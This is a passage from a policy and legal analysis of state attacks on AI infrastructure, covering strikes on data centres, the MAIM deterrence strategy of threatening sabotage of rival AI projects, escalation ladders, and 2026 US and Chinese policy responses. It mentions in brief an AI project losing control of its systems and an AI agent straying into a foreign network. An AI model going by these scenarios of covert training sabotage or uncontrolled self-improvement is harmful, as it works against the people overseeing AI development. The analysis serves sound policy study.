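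Many sites might meet those conditions. RUSI notes that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on the public cloud, and that Amazon hosts Maven, an American military system that helps find targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that the Amazon sites they hit supported enemy intelligence. But Amazon has data centres on several continents, so its hosting of Maven does not show that Maven was running in those buildings. Iran would have needed evidence about those sites, and it has not published any.

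An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The attacker must take precautions to spare civilians, and must not cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Late food deliveries do not count in that calculation, but deaths after an ambulance service lost its computers probably would, if the attacker could have foreseen them. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, thinks that the Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres probably broke the law. The Young Journalists Club concludes that Iran's strikes were lawful, but it is an Iranian state outlet and offers no facts about what the buildings contained. Whether Iran could lawfully use force on Emirati territory at all is a separate question.

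A site used only for training is harder to classify than one that runs services for an army. If the developer is building a targeting model for the armed forces, the site resembles an arms factory, which an enemy may usually attack before the weapons reach the front. If the developer is training a general model that soldiers might use next year, destroying the site seems to offer no definite military advantage. Most leading developers train general models, so an attacker would often have a weak case, though a defence contract would strengthen it.

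### What the strikes reveal about peacetime

The strikes showed how vulnerable data centres are. They are large, immobile and visible to satellites, and the fences and guards that keep people out don't stop drones. Segye Ilbo puts the cost of advanced protection, including drone detection, at up to 5 percent of construction costs, which would be as much as $1.5 billion for a site like Stargate UAE. Someone would still need permission to shoot down any drone that was detected.

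MiroHost's experience shows that spare capacity abroad can protect services better than walls do. Such capacity is less useful for training, because a developer can copy its data and weights to another country but would still need thousands of chips there to continue the run.

All these strikes came during wars, so they are poor evidence of how a government would respond to the bombing of an AI data centre in peacetime. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already exchanging missiles and drones with their enemies, so hitting one more kind of building added little to the risk of a military response. A state that bombed a training site in peacetime would be starting the violence. Every legal test described so far would count the bombing as a use of force, and a large strike would very probably be an armed attack. A threat to answer a bombing with force would be easier to believe than a threat to answer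 a cyberattack that way, which is probably the main reason nobody has bombed a training site in peacetime.

A state can still destroy equipment in peacetime without using missiles. On 18 October, someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania, and Lithuanian officials blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, so the attack may not have been aimed at the data centre itself. The strategist Phillips O'Brien, in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects data centres to become targets in conflicts short of war as states learn how much depends on them. If he is right, arson by hired amateurs is a more likely method than air strikes. A fire in the cooling plant could close a training site for as long as the invented cyberattack did. Starting one would take much less skill, and the police would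 at first be looking for an ordinary arsonist.

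## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's AI project

A government with AI training sites wants to deter other states from sabotaging them. Its rivals may want to threaten such sabotage to keep the government from building an AI system that would let it dominate them. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues based their strategy of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on these threats.

A similar idea had appeared in 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international ban on developing the most advanced AI. As David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Yudkowsky wanted the states that signed to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. MAIM, by contrast, could begin without a treaty, because each state would be protecting itself.

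### From a lead in AI to a threat of sabotage

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Its rivals would therefore see an attempt to get there first as a threat to their survival.
3. AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage.
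4. So rivals will threaten to sabotage such an attempt, and will carry out the threat if they have to.
5. States that expect this will not make the attempt.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered early critics and filled in some of these steps. They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow too large to close. On the third step, they point out that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. Protecting these sites would take a lot of time and effort and make the developer less competitive.

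In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney dispute the first step. They argue that progress may stay gradual, that China could steal the leading American model, and that nuclear weapons might still deter a state with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments cannot stake their security on AI companies being wrong about recursion. That is a good reason to watch a rival closely, but a government would need much more confidence before attacking one.

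In a later essay, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put his own odds on a version of the argument in which the United States leads and China threatens. He gave about 70 percent to China expecting to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gave 60 percent to Chinese attacks that set American AI back at least six months, and if that happened, 60 percent to the United States backing down. The chance of all three is

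$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25.$$

These probabilities are guesses, and changing them changes the result considerably. Adding ten percentage points to each raises it to 39 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15 percent. The second step also requires China to have carried out its attacks, but a threat that deterred perfectly would never be carried out. The 25 percent is therefore closer to the chance that sabotage would make the United States retreat than to the chance that the threat alone would.

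### Where the escalation ladder puts stolen weights

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks from quiet to violent. Abecassis explains that a state that starts with quieter attacks gives its rival a chance to back down and can find out whether harsher ones are needed.

| Rung, lowest first | What the rival state does | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable | Espionage |
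| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to make training go wrong secretly | Sabotage |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables chip cooling or a nearby power plant | Sabotage, possibly a use of force |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres | Use of force, and an armed attack if large enough |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | War, if fighting follows |

The paper's text does not mention stealing model weights when it describes espionage and sabotage, but its figure of the ladder puts stolen weights above the threshold for covert sabotage, beside degraded training runs. By the usual test this is a mistake, because copying weights is espionage.

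The placement makes more sense if what matters is the gap between the two states. If the leader's capability is $A$ and the rival's is $B$, the rival fears

$$A - B.$$

Sabotage narrows the gap by lowering $A$, and theft narrows it by raising $B$. A defender of MAIM made this point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, calling weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack". But theft doesn't reduce the other danger in the first premise, that a reckless project might lose control of its AI. A thief who copies the model leaves that project running and starts a second one.

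Two governments could easily interpret this rung differently. Suppose Chinese hackers steal an American model's weights and regard the theft as ordinary spying. If American officials use the ladder in the figure, they will conclude that China has begun sabotage, and may sabotage a Chinese training run in return. China would then think the United States had escalated first. Conversely, if China meant the theft as a warning, the United States might take it for ordinary espionage and carry on. A ladder can prevent misunderstandings only if both sides agree on the order of the rungs, and weight theft is probably the act they are most likely to disagree about.

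MAIM also makes it harder to guard model weights. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that a project's security would have to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, yet be weak enough for rival states to see its progress and sabotage it. That is about SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels. Delaney therefore advises anyone who favours MAIM not to aim for SL5, the top level. A developer could perhaps secure its weights and leave its cooling plant open to sabotage, but foreign spies would still need to see enough of its research to judge how dangerous it was.

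### Whether the threat is coercive

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and its rivals are only trying to keep some balance of power.

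This reply is about whether the threat is justified, but a justified threat can still be coercive. MAIM has to be coercive to work, since its purpose is to make another government give up a project it wants. A government that says "stop this project or we will disable it" makes its demand openly, unlike a silent saboteur. Even Britain, which accepts no separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, could therefore probably call the sabotage a forbidden intervention. The UN Charter also forbids threats of force, which would include a threat to bomb data centres unless the threatening state had a right of self-defence.

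### Deterrence without retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or uncertain for AI. With nuclear weapons, a government can see a missile coming, know who fired it and be sure of hitting back, whereas an AI project could be hidden, an attack could be hard to trace, and a counterattack might fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution. States would sabotage a project because it seemed dangerous, without waiting to be attacked, and a developer that expects sabotage may be deterred even if it doesn't know who would commit it. This is largely right. Sabotage deters by denial, meaning that it lowers the project's chance of success, and this works without attribution. Attribution still matters if the saboteur wants to negotiate afterwards.

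The reply does less to answer Wildeford and Delaney's other point, that a state might be too afraid of retaliation to carry out the sabotage. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja mention much the same threat when arguing that vague warnings can deter. They note that no rival has blacked out the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly what would bring a nuclear response. But if that threat keeps China from attacking American power plants, it should also discourage China from moving to the third rung of the ladder, where the targets include power plants.

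They also compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, a long campaign of sabotage followed by air strikes. The campaign shows that states will attack a project they fear. It is a poor example of deterrence, because Iran kept enriching uranium through the sabotage and the two countries were at war by 2026. Iran was also much weaker than the United States, whereas an attacker that tried the same thing on China or the United States would face a nuclear power.

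Mazarr makes a related criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

### How certain the sabotage would have to be

The RAND critics raised the simpler objection that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its AI project, since it would lose roughly as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged.

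Suppose the project is worth $G$ to the state if it succeeds, and the state loses $L$ if sabotage stops it. Stopping voluntarily is worth nothing either way. If $s$ is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the state does better to give up only when

$$(1-s)\,G < sL, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

With invented values of 1,000 for $G$ and 50 for $L$, the sabotage would need a more than 95 percent chance of working. The required chance rises with the size of the prize, and MAIM's first premise is that the prize is enormous.

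Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to stopping a rival's AI project, because developers can go back to saved copies of their models. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are spread across many sites with different owners. Engineers who noticed an attack could also switch off the power to the remaining chips. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of a few very large sites, so the disagreement is partly about whether a saboteur must stop one training run or a whole industry. Stopping one run is much easier, but the developer can then start another.

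A saboteur who cannot raise $s$ can raise $L$ by threatening more than the project. If $L$ were also 1,000, sabotage would need only an even chance of success. Abecassis worries about this because it would mean attacking targets unrelated to AI, and such threats are more likely to end in war. He concedes that a cautious government might give up a project that would probably fail, even if the possible prize gave it a positive expected value.

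Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may choose safer methods if rivals tie their threats to recursion. If it hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will at least know its intentions. The first two points are reasonable, though they describe slowing and steering a rival more than deterring one. The third is dangerous because a developer that hardens its sites to prevent theft of its weights would look much the same.

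There is a little evidence on which outcome to expect. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept building AI, but more slowly. He had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes stop the work. These were only a few games, but the results fit Root's model, in which mutual sabotage was the equilibrium. Having the two states interact repeatedly, which often helps cooperation, made the competition worse in the model, as did powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike.

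### Red lines and the speed of progress

Abecassis also objects that the forbidden act has no clear starting point. AI companies automate their research gradually, so a state could take many small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will usually be better at AI research as well, even if nobody intended that. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and later improvements can add more. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, perhaps quickly, since some people expect a recursion to produce superintelligence within weeks.

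Hendrycks and Khoja draw a red line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI on their own. They say that in most projections this recursion would take months or years, long enough to interrupt it. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. Courts enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably", and American threats protect the power grid even though no one has defined how much damage is too much. States could begin with a vague warning and clarify it through talks or small initial attacks.

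A vague threat can deter, but vagueness about the response is much more tolerable when the act is visible than when it is hidden. Everyone can see a blackout, so only the response is uncertain. The same is true in Delaney's example, in which Russia sends a drone into NATO airspace without knowing when someone will shoot it down, because radar can follow the drone. With AI research, a rival may not know that anything has happened.

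Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of the timing may be right, but a few months would give a government little time to notice the recursion, convince its own leaders and find a way in before the rival finished. Investigators took longer than that to discover most of the intrusions at SolarWinds. The government could draw the line earlier, for example at building very large data centres, which satellites can see. Abecassis prefers this, but it would also stop a great deal of useful AI work.

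### Mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that the United States and China cannot watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. (Hendrycks edits *AI Frontiers*, the magazine that published both this criticism and his reply.) Arnold gives four reasons:

1. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms. DeepSeek developed its R1 model far more cheaply than leading American models, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials.
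2. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it.
3. Research is spread over many laboratories. In the United States alone, at least a dozen develop leading models.
4. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

A government may be dominated by a rival if it misses a real breakthrough, or may attack needlessly if it believes in one that hasn't happened. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and American officials mistakenly conclude that it is racing to superintelligence.

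False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 large AI projects were dangerous, an intelligence service that spotted 90 percent of those and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the others would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If its government sabotaged every project it suspected, nearly three-quarters of the attacks would hit ordinary projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that states would fear each other's projects anyway, and that MAIM at least adds talks, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder. This is their weakest reply. Misreading a rival's project is always harmful, but a government with no plan to sabotage anyone might respond to a false alarm by spending more on research, whereas a government committed to MAIM would be expected to attack.

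The proposed inspections would help a great deal, but Arnold points out that some of the necessary technology does not yet exist. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to get rivals to accept inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when the threat applies. Spying might solve this problem, since intelligence services will watch foreign AI projects whatever anyone decides about MAIM. MAIM would then depend at first on spying, the source of information Arnold trusts least.

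### Building superintelligence as an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja write that "pursuing ASI dominance can be considered an act of war" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). If that were right, sabotaging the project would be a defence against a war the developer had started.

Training an AI model is not an act of war by Thomas Rid's definition. The state training it may have a political purpose, but training kills nobody and compels nobody to do anything. Nor is it an act of war by Stone's broader definition, since nobody has used force. The state could commit an act of war later, for example by using the model to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. It could also threaten force by announcing that it would do so unless the rival gave way.

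The law also does not treat acquiring power as an attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limits. States have accepted limits on nuclear weapons by treaty, but they have not agreed to any on superintelligence.

The better legal argument is anticipatory self-defence, the disputed right to use force before an attack arrives. The classic test comes from 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". France now takes a similar position, that it may strike first against a serious attack that is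 imminent and certain.

A superintelligence project would rarely meet that test. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states would see it as an "imminent threat", but the test requires an imminent *attack*, and the project may be years from completion and have no plan to attack anyone. "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposed MAIM, called the sabotage "preventive". Lawyers generally use that word for force against a more distant danger, and most of them consider such force unlawful. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to keep the country from making nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

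Some lawyers read "imminent" more loosely. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would let a state act at the last moment when it could still defend itself, provided the other side was clearly committed to attacking. A rival might well have no later chance to defend itself once superintelligence existed, so sabotage under MAIM could meet the timing condition. But the rival would also have to show that the developer had decided to attack, and the developer's wish to build superintelligence first doesn't show that.

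A project losing control of its AI would not be an attack, so a state that acted against the project to prevent this could plead necessity more plausibly than self-defence. Necessity does not require the developer to have done anything wrong, but it could hardly excuse an air strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja fairly point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments may come to see superintelligence as a grave provocation. Wildeford and Delaney agree that MAIM needs norms to change, since people now regard training a model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. So the claim is best read as a proposal for what "war" should mean. It is a risky proposal because the United States and China could each apply it to the other at the same time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies plan a recursion, so a hostile government could easily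 find evidence.

The proposal also reverses who uses the label. Normally a victim calls an attack war to threaten the attacker, but here the attacker would use the word to excuse its own sabotage. The victim could still call that sabotage an act of war. Once both sides had said they were at war, each would find it harder to stop at the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja do not need the word for their argument, which requires only that a state fears for its survival, as it can in peacetime.

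### Chinese views and the American alternatives

MAIM also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the strategy for general readers, predicts that Xi Jinping would threaten sabotage if the United States neared superintelligence, and that Washington might do the same if China neared it. It predicts the same of Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of building superintelligence first. Delaney thinks that Russia may therefore have the stronger motive.

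Accounts of Chinese thinking give little support to the prediction about Xi. Mazarr, writing around the start of 2026, says most reports find that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and do not see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. Delaney says influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These are outsiders' summaries, and officials who were preparing sabotage would be unlikely to say so. But if these summaries are accurate, China does not yet accept MAIM's first premise, and a government that does not fear a rival's AI project has no reason to threaten to sabotage it. China could change its mind quickly after an American breakthrough, when there would be least time to agree on an escalation ladder.

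Two of the RAND critics have since proposed strategies that rely on resilience. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare their societies for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

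Both strategies call for governments to protect the sites that MAIM would leave exposed. Under MAIM a heavily protected data centre is a provocation, whereas Mazarr thinks it removes a rival's temptation to strike first. His view fits better with deterring theft, because protection also helps keep spies away from the weights. Barnett and Scher, who think mutual sabotage threats carry a high risk of war, favour a third option, an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, but if China did the same, the United States could not watch Chinese projects as closely as he recommends.

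## What governments have said they would do about attacks on AI

MAIM and its alternatives are researchers' proposals. Governments have published more promises to protect AI developers than threats against attackers. None appears to have announced a penalty for stealing a model's weights or sabotaging a training run.

### American promises since 2024

In October 2024, President Biden made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services through the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. The memorandum described this task as a "top-tier intelligence priority", as quoted by Gekker and colleagues. This designation set a priority for American agencies but did not threaten attackers with punishment. President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026.

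The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a similar aim. Kurosaki cites its priority of safeguarding American AI against theft and misuse, and Gekker and colleagues cite its warning about rivals free-riding on American innovation. Gekker and colleagues looked for stated consequences but cite none from the plan.

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House published in March, comes closest to a threat. In it, the administration lists data centres as critical infrastructure, alongside the power grid and hospitals, and promises to secure the "data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI". It also promises to "impose consequences" on attackers and says it will not confine its responses to cyberspace. As examples of what its cyber forces can support, it cites the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's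 leader, Nicolás Maduro.

The strategy does not connect those consequences to AI models, and a foreign intelligence service that stole model weights would probably not expect to be treated as Maduro was. For spying, the administration promises to "pursue hackers and spies" and to "unveil and embarrass" their work, which probably means criminal charges and public blame. Russian and Chinese services have already endured both. The White House (2026) said the strategy was addressed to adversaries as well as Americans. But each of its six parts mirrors earlier government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), so an adversary who doubted the earlier threats has little reason to believe these.

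On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" official policy, but most of its instructions concern other things. Agencies must strengthen the government's own networks and help companies find and fix software flaws. Prosecutors must give priority to people who use AI to break into computers, which is a different problem from attacks on AI companies. Kurosaki writes that the order directs agencies to defend AI systems as critical national infrastructure, but it contains no such instruction. The March strategy is closer to his description, since it does list data centres.

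Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25, and it offers developers the most practical help. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI, including against distillation. The officials could share threat intelligence, help vet staff, run practice attacks and improve the physical security of data centres.

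All of this is deterrence by denial. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from failures and attacks, and doesn't mention retaliation. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may go beyond denial. But a secret threat can deter an attacker only if someone tells them about it, as Obama reportedly did when he warned Putin privately in 2016.

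### American allies

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and the American technology policy institute ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. Kurosaki writes that the declaration commits signatories to protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control".

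The actual wording of the *Pax Silica Declaration* is weaker. The signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing "our respective policies" for that purpose. Each country keeps its own policy, and none promises to act if a foreign state attacks another member's data centre. Still, the declaration's phrase "undue access" describes the theft of model weights well, and a victim could quote it when asking other members to join sanctions.

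This weakens part of Kurosaki's larger argument. He reads the June order, the declaration and the repealed export rule on model weights as implicit claims that stealing or poisoning AI is wrongful. The order and the declaration show that governments want to prevent theft, but they are poor evidence that those governments think international law forbids it.

According to Kurosaki, Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan calls AI computing facilities "critical strategic assets". But Britain still does not accept the rule of sovereignty that would make it unlawful to copy the model weights stored in them. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that leading AI models would transform cyberattack and defence within months. Kurosaki points out that the agencies did not explain what legal basis they would have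 for responding if a state attacked the infrastructure behind those models.

The EU's AI Act makes owners responsible for protecting their high-risk AI systems. Once the relevant rules apply, these systems must be able to withstand data poisoning. This could make an attack less likely to succeed, but it does not threaten the attacker.

### The October sanctions and China's reply

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that make AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Within a week the Chinese state newspaper China Daily carried a warning in reply in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

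When the State Department did impose sanctions over stolen AI secrets, on 19 October, it chose different companies. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) names Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had funded it. The other three are linked to MiraclePlus.

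The case shows that a government can punish a theft without settling what to call it. After a jury convicted Ding, a judge threw out the economic espionage counts and sentenced him to a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors have appealed to reinstate the espionage counts. The State Department did not need those counts, because it accused Zhisuan of taking part in or benefiting from "significant theft of trade secrets".

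Punishing the investor was also sensible, since people who fund start-ups usually want to do business abroad. But the punishment came about two years after prosecutors charged Ding in 2024, and the companies kept whatever advantage they had gained in the meantime. An intelligence service planning to steal weights over a network may also think that punishing a small company and its backers has little to do with its own plans.

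On the same day, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and other companies of distillation, but the department's stated reason for the ban was that using DeepSeek's models could send sensitive data to China. DeepSeek could not expect to escape the ban by giving up distillation, so the ban is unlikely to deter DeepSeek from distilling models.

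China's commerce ministry objected to both measures the next day. It said that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). That promise is about as vague as the American threats, and it concerns sanctions and bans, not attacks. Chinese officials do not appear to have said publicly what they would do if another state stole or sabotaged a Chinese model.

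### The US–China incident channel

The ministry also urged the United States to use the two countries' new dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue at their September summit, and the White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

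The U.S. and China were still developing their direct alert channel in November. It would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). For example, if an American company's agent strayed into a Chinese network, an early warning through the channel could help show that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

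The channel is much less useful against deliberate attacks, because no government will report a theft it committed. It might even help a saboteur. If Chinese hackers had tampered with a new model's training, and American officials told China that the model was behaving strangely, China would learn that the tampering had worked.

It also depends on information that the American and Chinese governments may not have. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report security incidents to the government. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but several ministries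 and agencies share supervision of AI.

Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The understanding covers how armies use AI, so it would not protect a training site from sabotage.

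### The case for a declared policy

The 2026 documents support Gekker and colleagues' finding that the United States has no declared policy on attacks on AI assets. The October sanctions are only a partial exception, because the government punished a theft of AI secrets without having announced a general policy.

Gekker and colleagues list a strategy to fill this gap among their ten most important priorities. They argue that a government without a declared policy will end up reacting to each incident, and will then risk escalation without the benefit of prevention. This is mostly right, although punishing one attacker can still warn the next.

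They propose a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public declaration to influence adversaries. Both would be backed by graduated responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, so that stealing weights, sabotaging infrastructure, attacking suppliers and coercing AI staff would each lead to a proportionate response.

Gekker and colleagues offer a plan for making a policy, but they do not say which response belongs to which act. They leave the principles to independent researchers, who would also study the government's legal powers and how adversaries might interpret different threats. Senior officials would then have to get several departments to agree, and no office is currently responsible for doing so. The plan is reasonable for a first step but leaves the hardest choices open.

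They do not want a public list matching each act with a penalty, because the government needs freedom to deal with cases it did not foresee. This approach suits sabotage better than weight theft. A saboteur already expects some punishment and may fear the worst, but a thief who expects the usual mild response to spying will not change his mind because the government says it has a secret plan.

### Harm, target or access

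Even a vague declaration has to make clear which acts it covers. A government could define them by effect (the harm done), by target (any attack on a listed AI asset) or by means (any unauthorised access). The definitions by effect and by means resemble two of the positions in the legal debate on sovereignty, but a government can threaten sanctions whether or not either position is correct.

In each cell of the table, the response is the heaviest one that an attacker would probably believe.

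| Act | Threshold by effect | Threshold by target | Threshold by means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy a model's weights | Does not count, because the developer's machines still work. Criminal charges and expulsions, as for other spying | Counts. Sanctions on companies that use the weights | Counts. Criminal charges and expulsions, since the victim spies too |
| Someone secretly tampers with a model | Counts once harm appears. Sanctions, perhaps years late | Counts on discovery. Sanctions | Counts if the attacker broke in, but not if he poisoned public web pages. Criminal charges and expulsions |
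| Hackers disable a training site for three months | Counts. Heavy sanctions and hacking in return | Counts. Heavy sanctions and hacking in return | Counts, but only as a break-in. Criminal charges and limited sanctions |
| Drones destroy a training site in peacetime | Counts. Military force | Counts. Military force | Does not count, because nobody entered a network. The victim needs a separate threat |

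A threshold based on harm is closest to what governments already do, and it keeps the punishment in proportion. Its main fault is leaving out the theft of model weights. Attackers could also stay just below the threshold, as Nye warned, or they might misjudge it. If a government had promised heavy sanctions for any attack that cost more than $500 million, an attack meant to cost $400 million that ended up costing $600 million would force the government to act or lose credibility, even in the middle of a crisis it was trying to calm. Private ownership is another problem, because the company knows the losses and may prefer to hide them from its investors.

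A list of protected assets would cover theft and tampering as soon as either was discovered. Gekker and colleagues worry that naming assets might tell adversaries what is valuable and vulnerable. This objection is weak for the largest sites, since Iran threatened Stargate UAE without an American list. It is stronger for an obscure supplier or the building where a developer keeps its backup copies.

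A government could declare a class of models protected without giving their addresses. The June executive order already creates such a class, "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA designates after classified tests of their hacking ability. The order does not threaten retaliation for attacks on these models, but a later policy could. For that threat to deter attackers, the government would have to tell them which models it covered.

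The list would also be a public promise to defend private companies, and a company that relied on it might spend less on its own security. The government would therefore have reason to demand good security in return, whereas NSPM-11 calls only for willing partners. The government would also have to decide whether the promise covered American data centres abroad, such as those Iran hit in the Emirates. Attackers might also conclude that they could safely attack anything not on the list.

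A ban on unauthorised access would spare the victim from having to work out what the intruder wanted, which would help in a case like Volt Typhoon. But if the United States promised sanctions for every break-in at an AI company, China could adopt the same rule and apply it to American spies. In the same memorandum that offers to protect American AI, Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on threatening foreign AI technologies "across the AI technology stack". They can do some of that without hacking, but probably not all.

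Such a broad rule would also be hard to enforce. If $N$ intrusions a year cross the threshold and the government can manage $R$ serious responses, the average chance of punishment is

$$q = \frac{R}{N}.$$

Suppose the government discovers 200 intrusions into AI companies and their suppliers, traces them all, and can respond seriously to ten. Then $q$ is 5 percent. If only 20 of the intrusions involved theft from a listed asset or tampering with one, limiting the threshold to those 20 would raise $q$ to 50 percent. Under a rule covering all 200, the government would presumably still punish the worst cases first, but attackers would see 190 violations go unpunished and could easily conclude that theirs would be too.

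A government could also combine the thresholds, using a list to determine which attacks the policy covers and the harm done to determine how severe the response should be. Stealing weights from a listed developer would bring sanctions, disabling its training site would bring heavier ones, and destroying the site could bring military force. An intruder who had taken and damaged nothing would get a protest and a demand to leave. This is close to the graduated approach that Gekker and colleagues want, and attackers would only have to believe threats that a government might plausibly carry out.

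Kurosaki cites a count of nearly 130 national projects to build AI free of foreign control, in more than 50 countries, as of January 2026. He expects states to favour stricter rules when they have more AI of their own to protect. They may, but a state can want to protect its own models and still try to steal another's. Reciprocity would also remain a problem, because if the United States sanctioned companies for using stolen American weights, it would have to expect the same treatment for American companies that used stolen Chinese ones.
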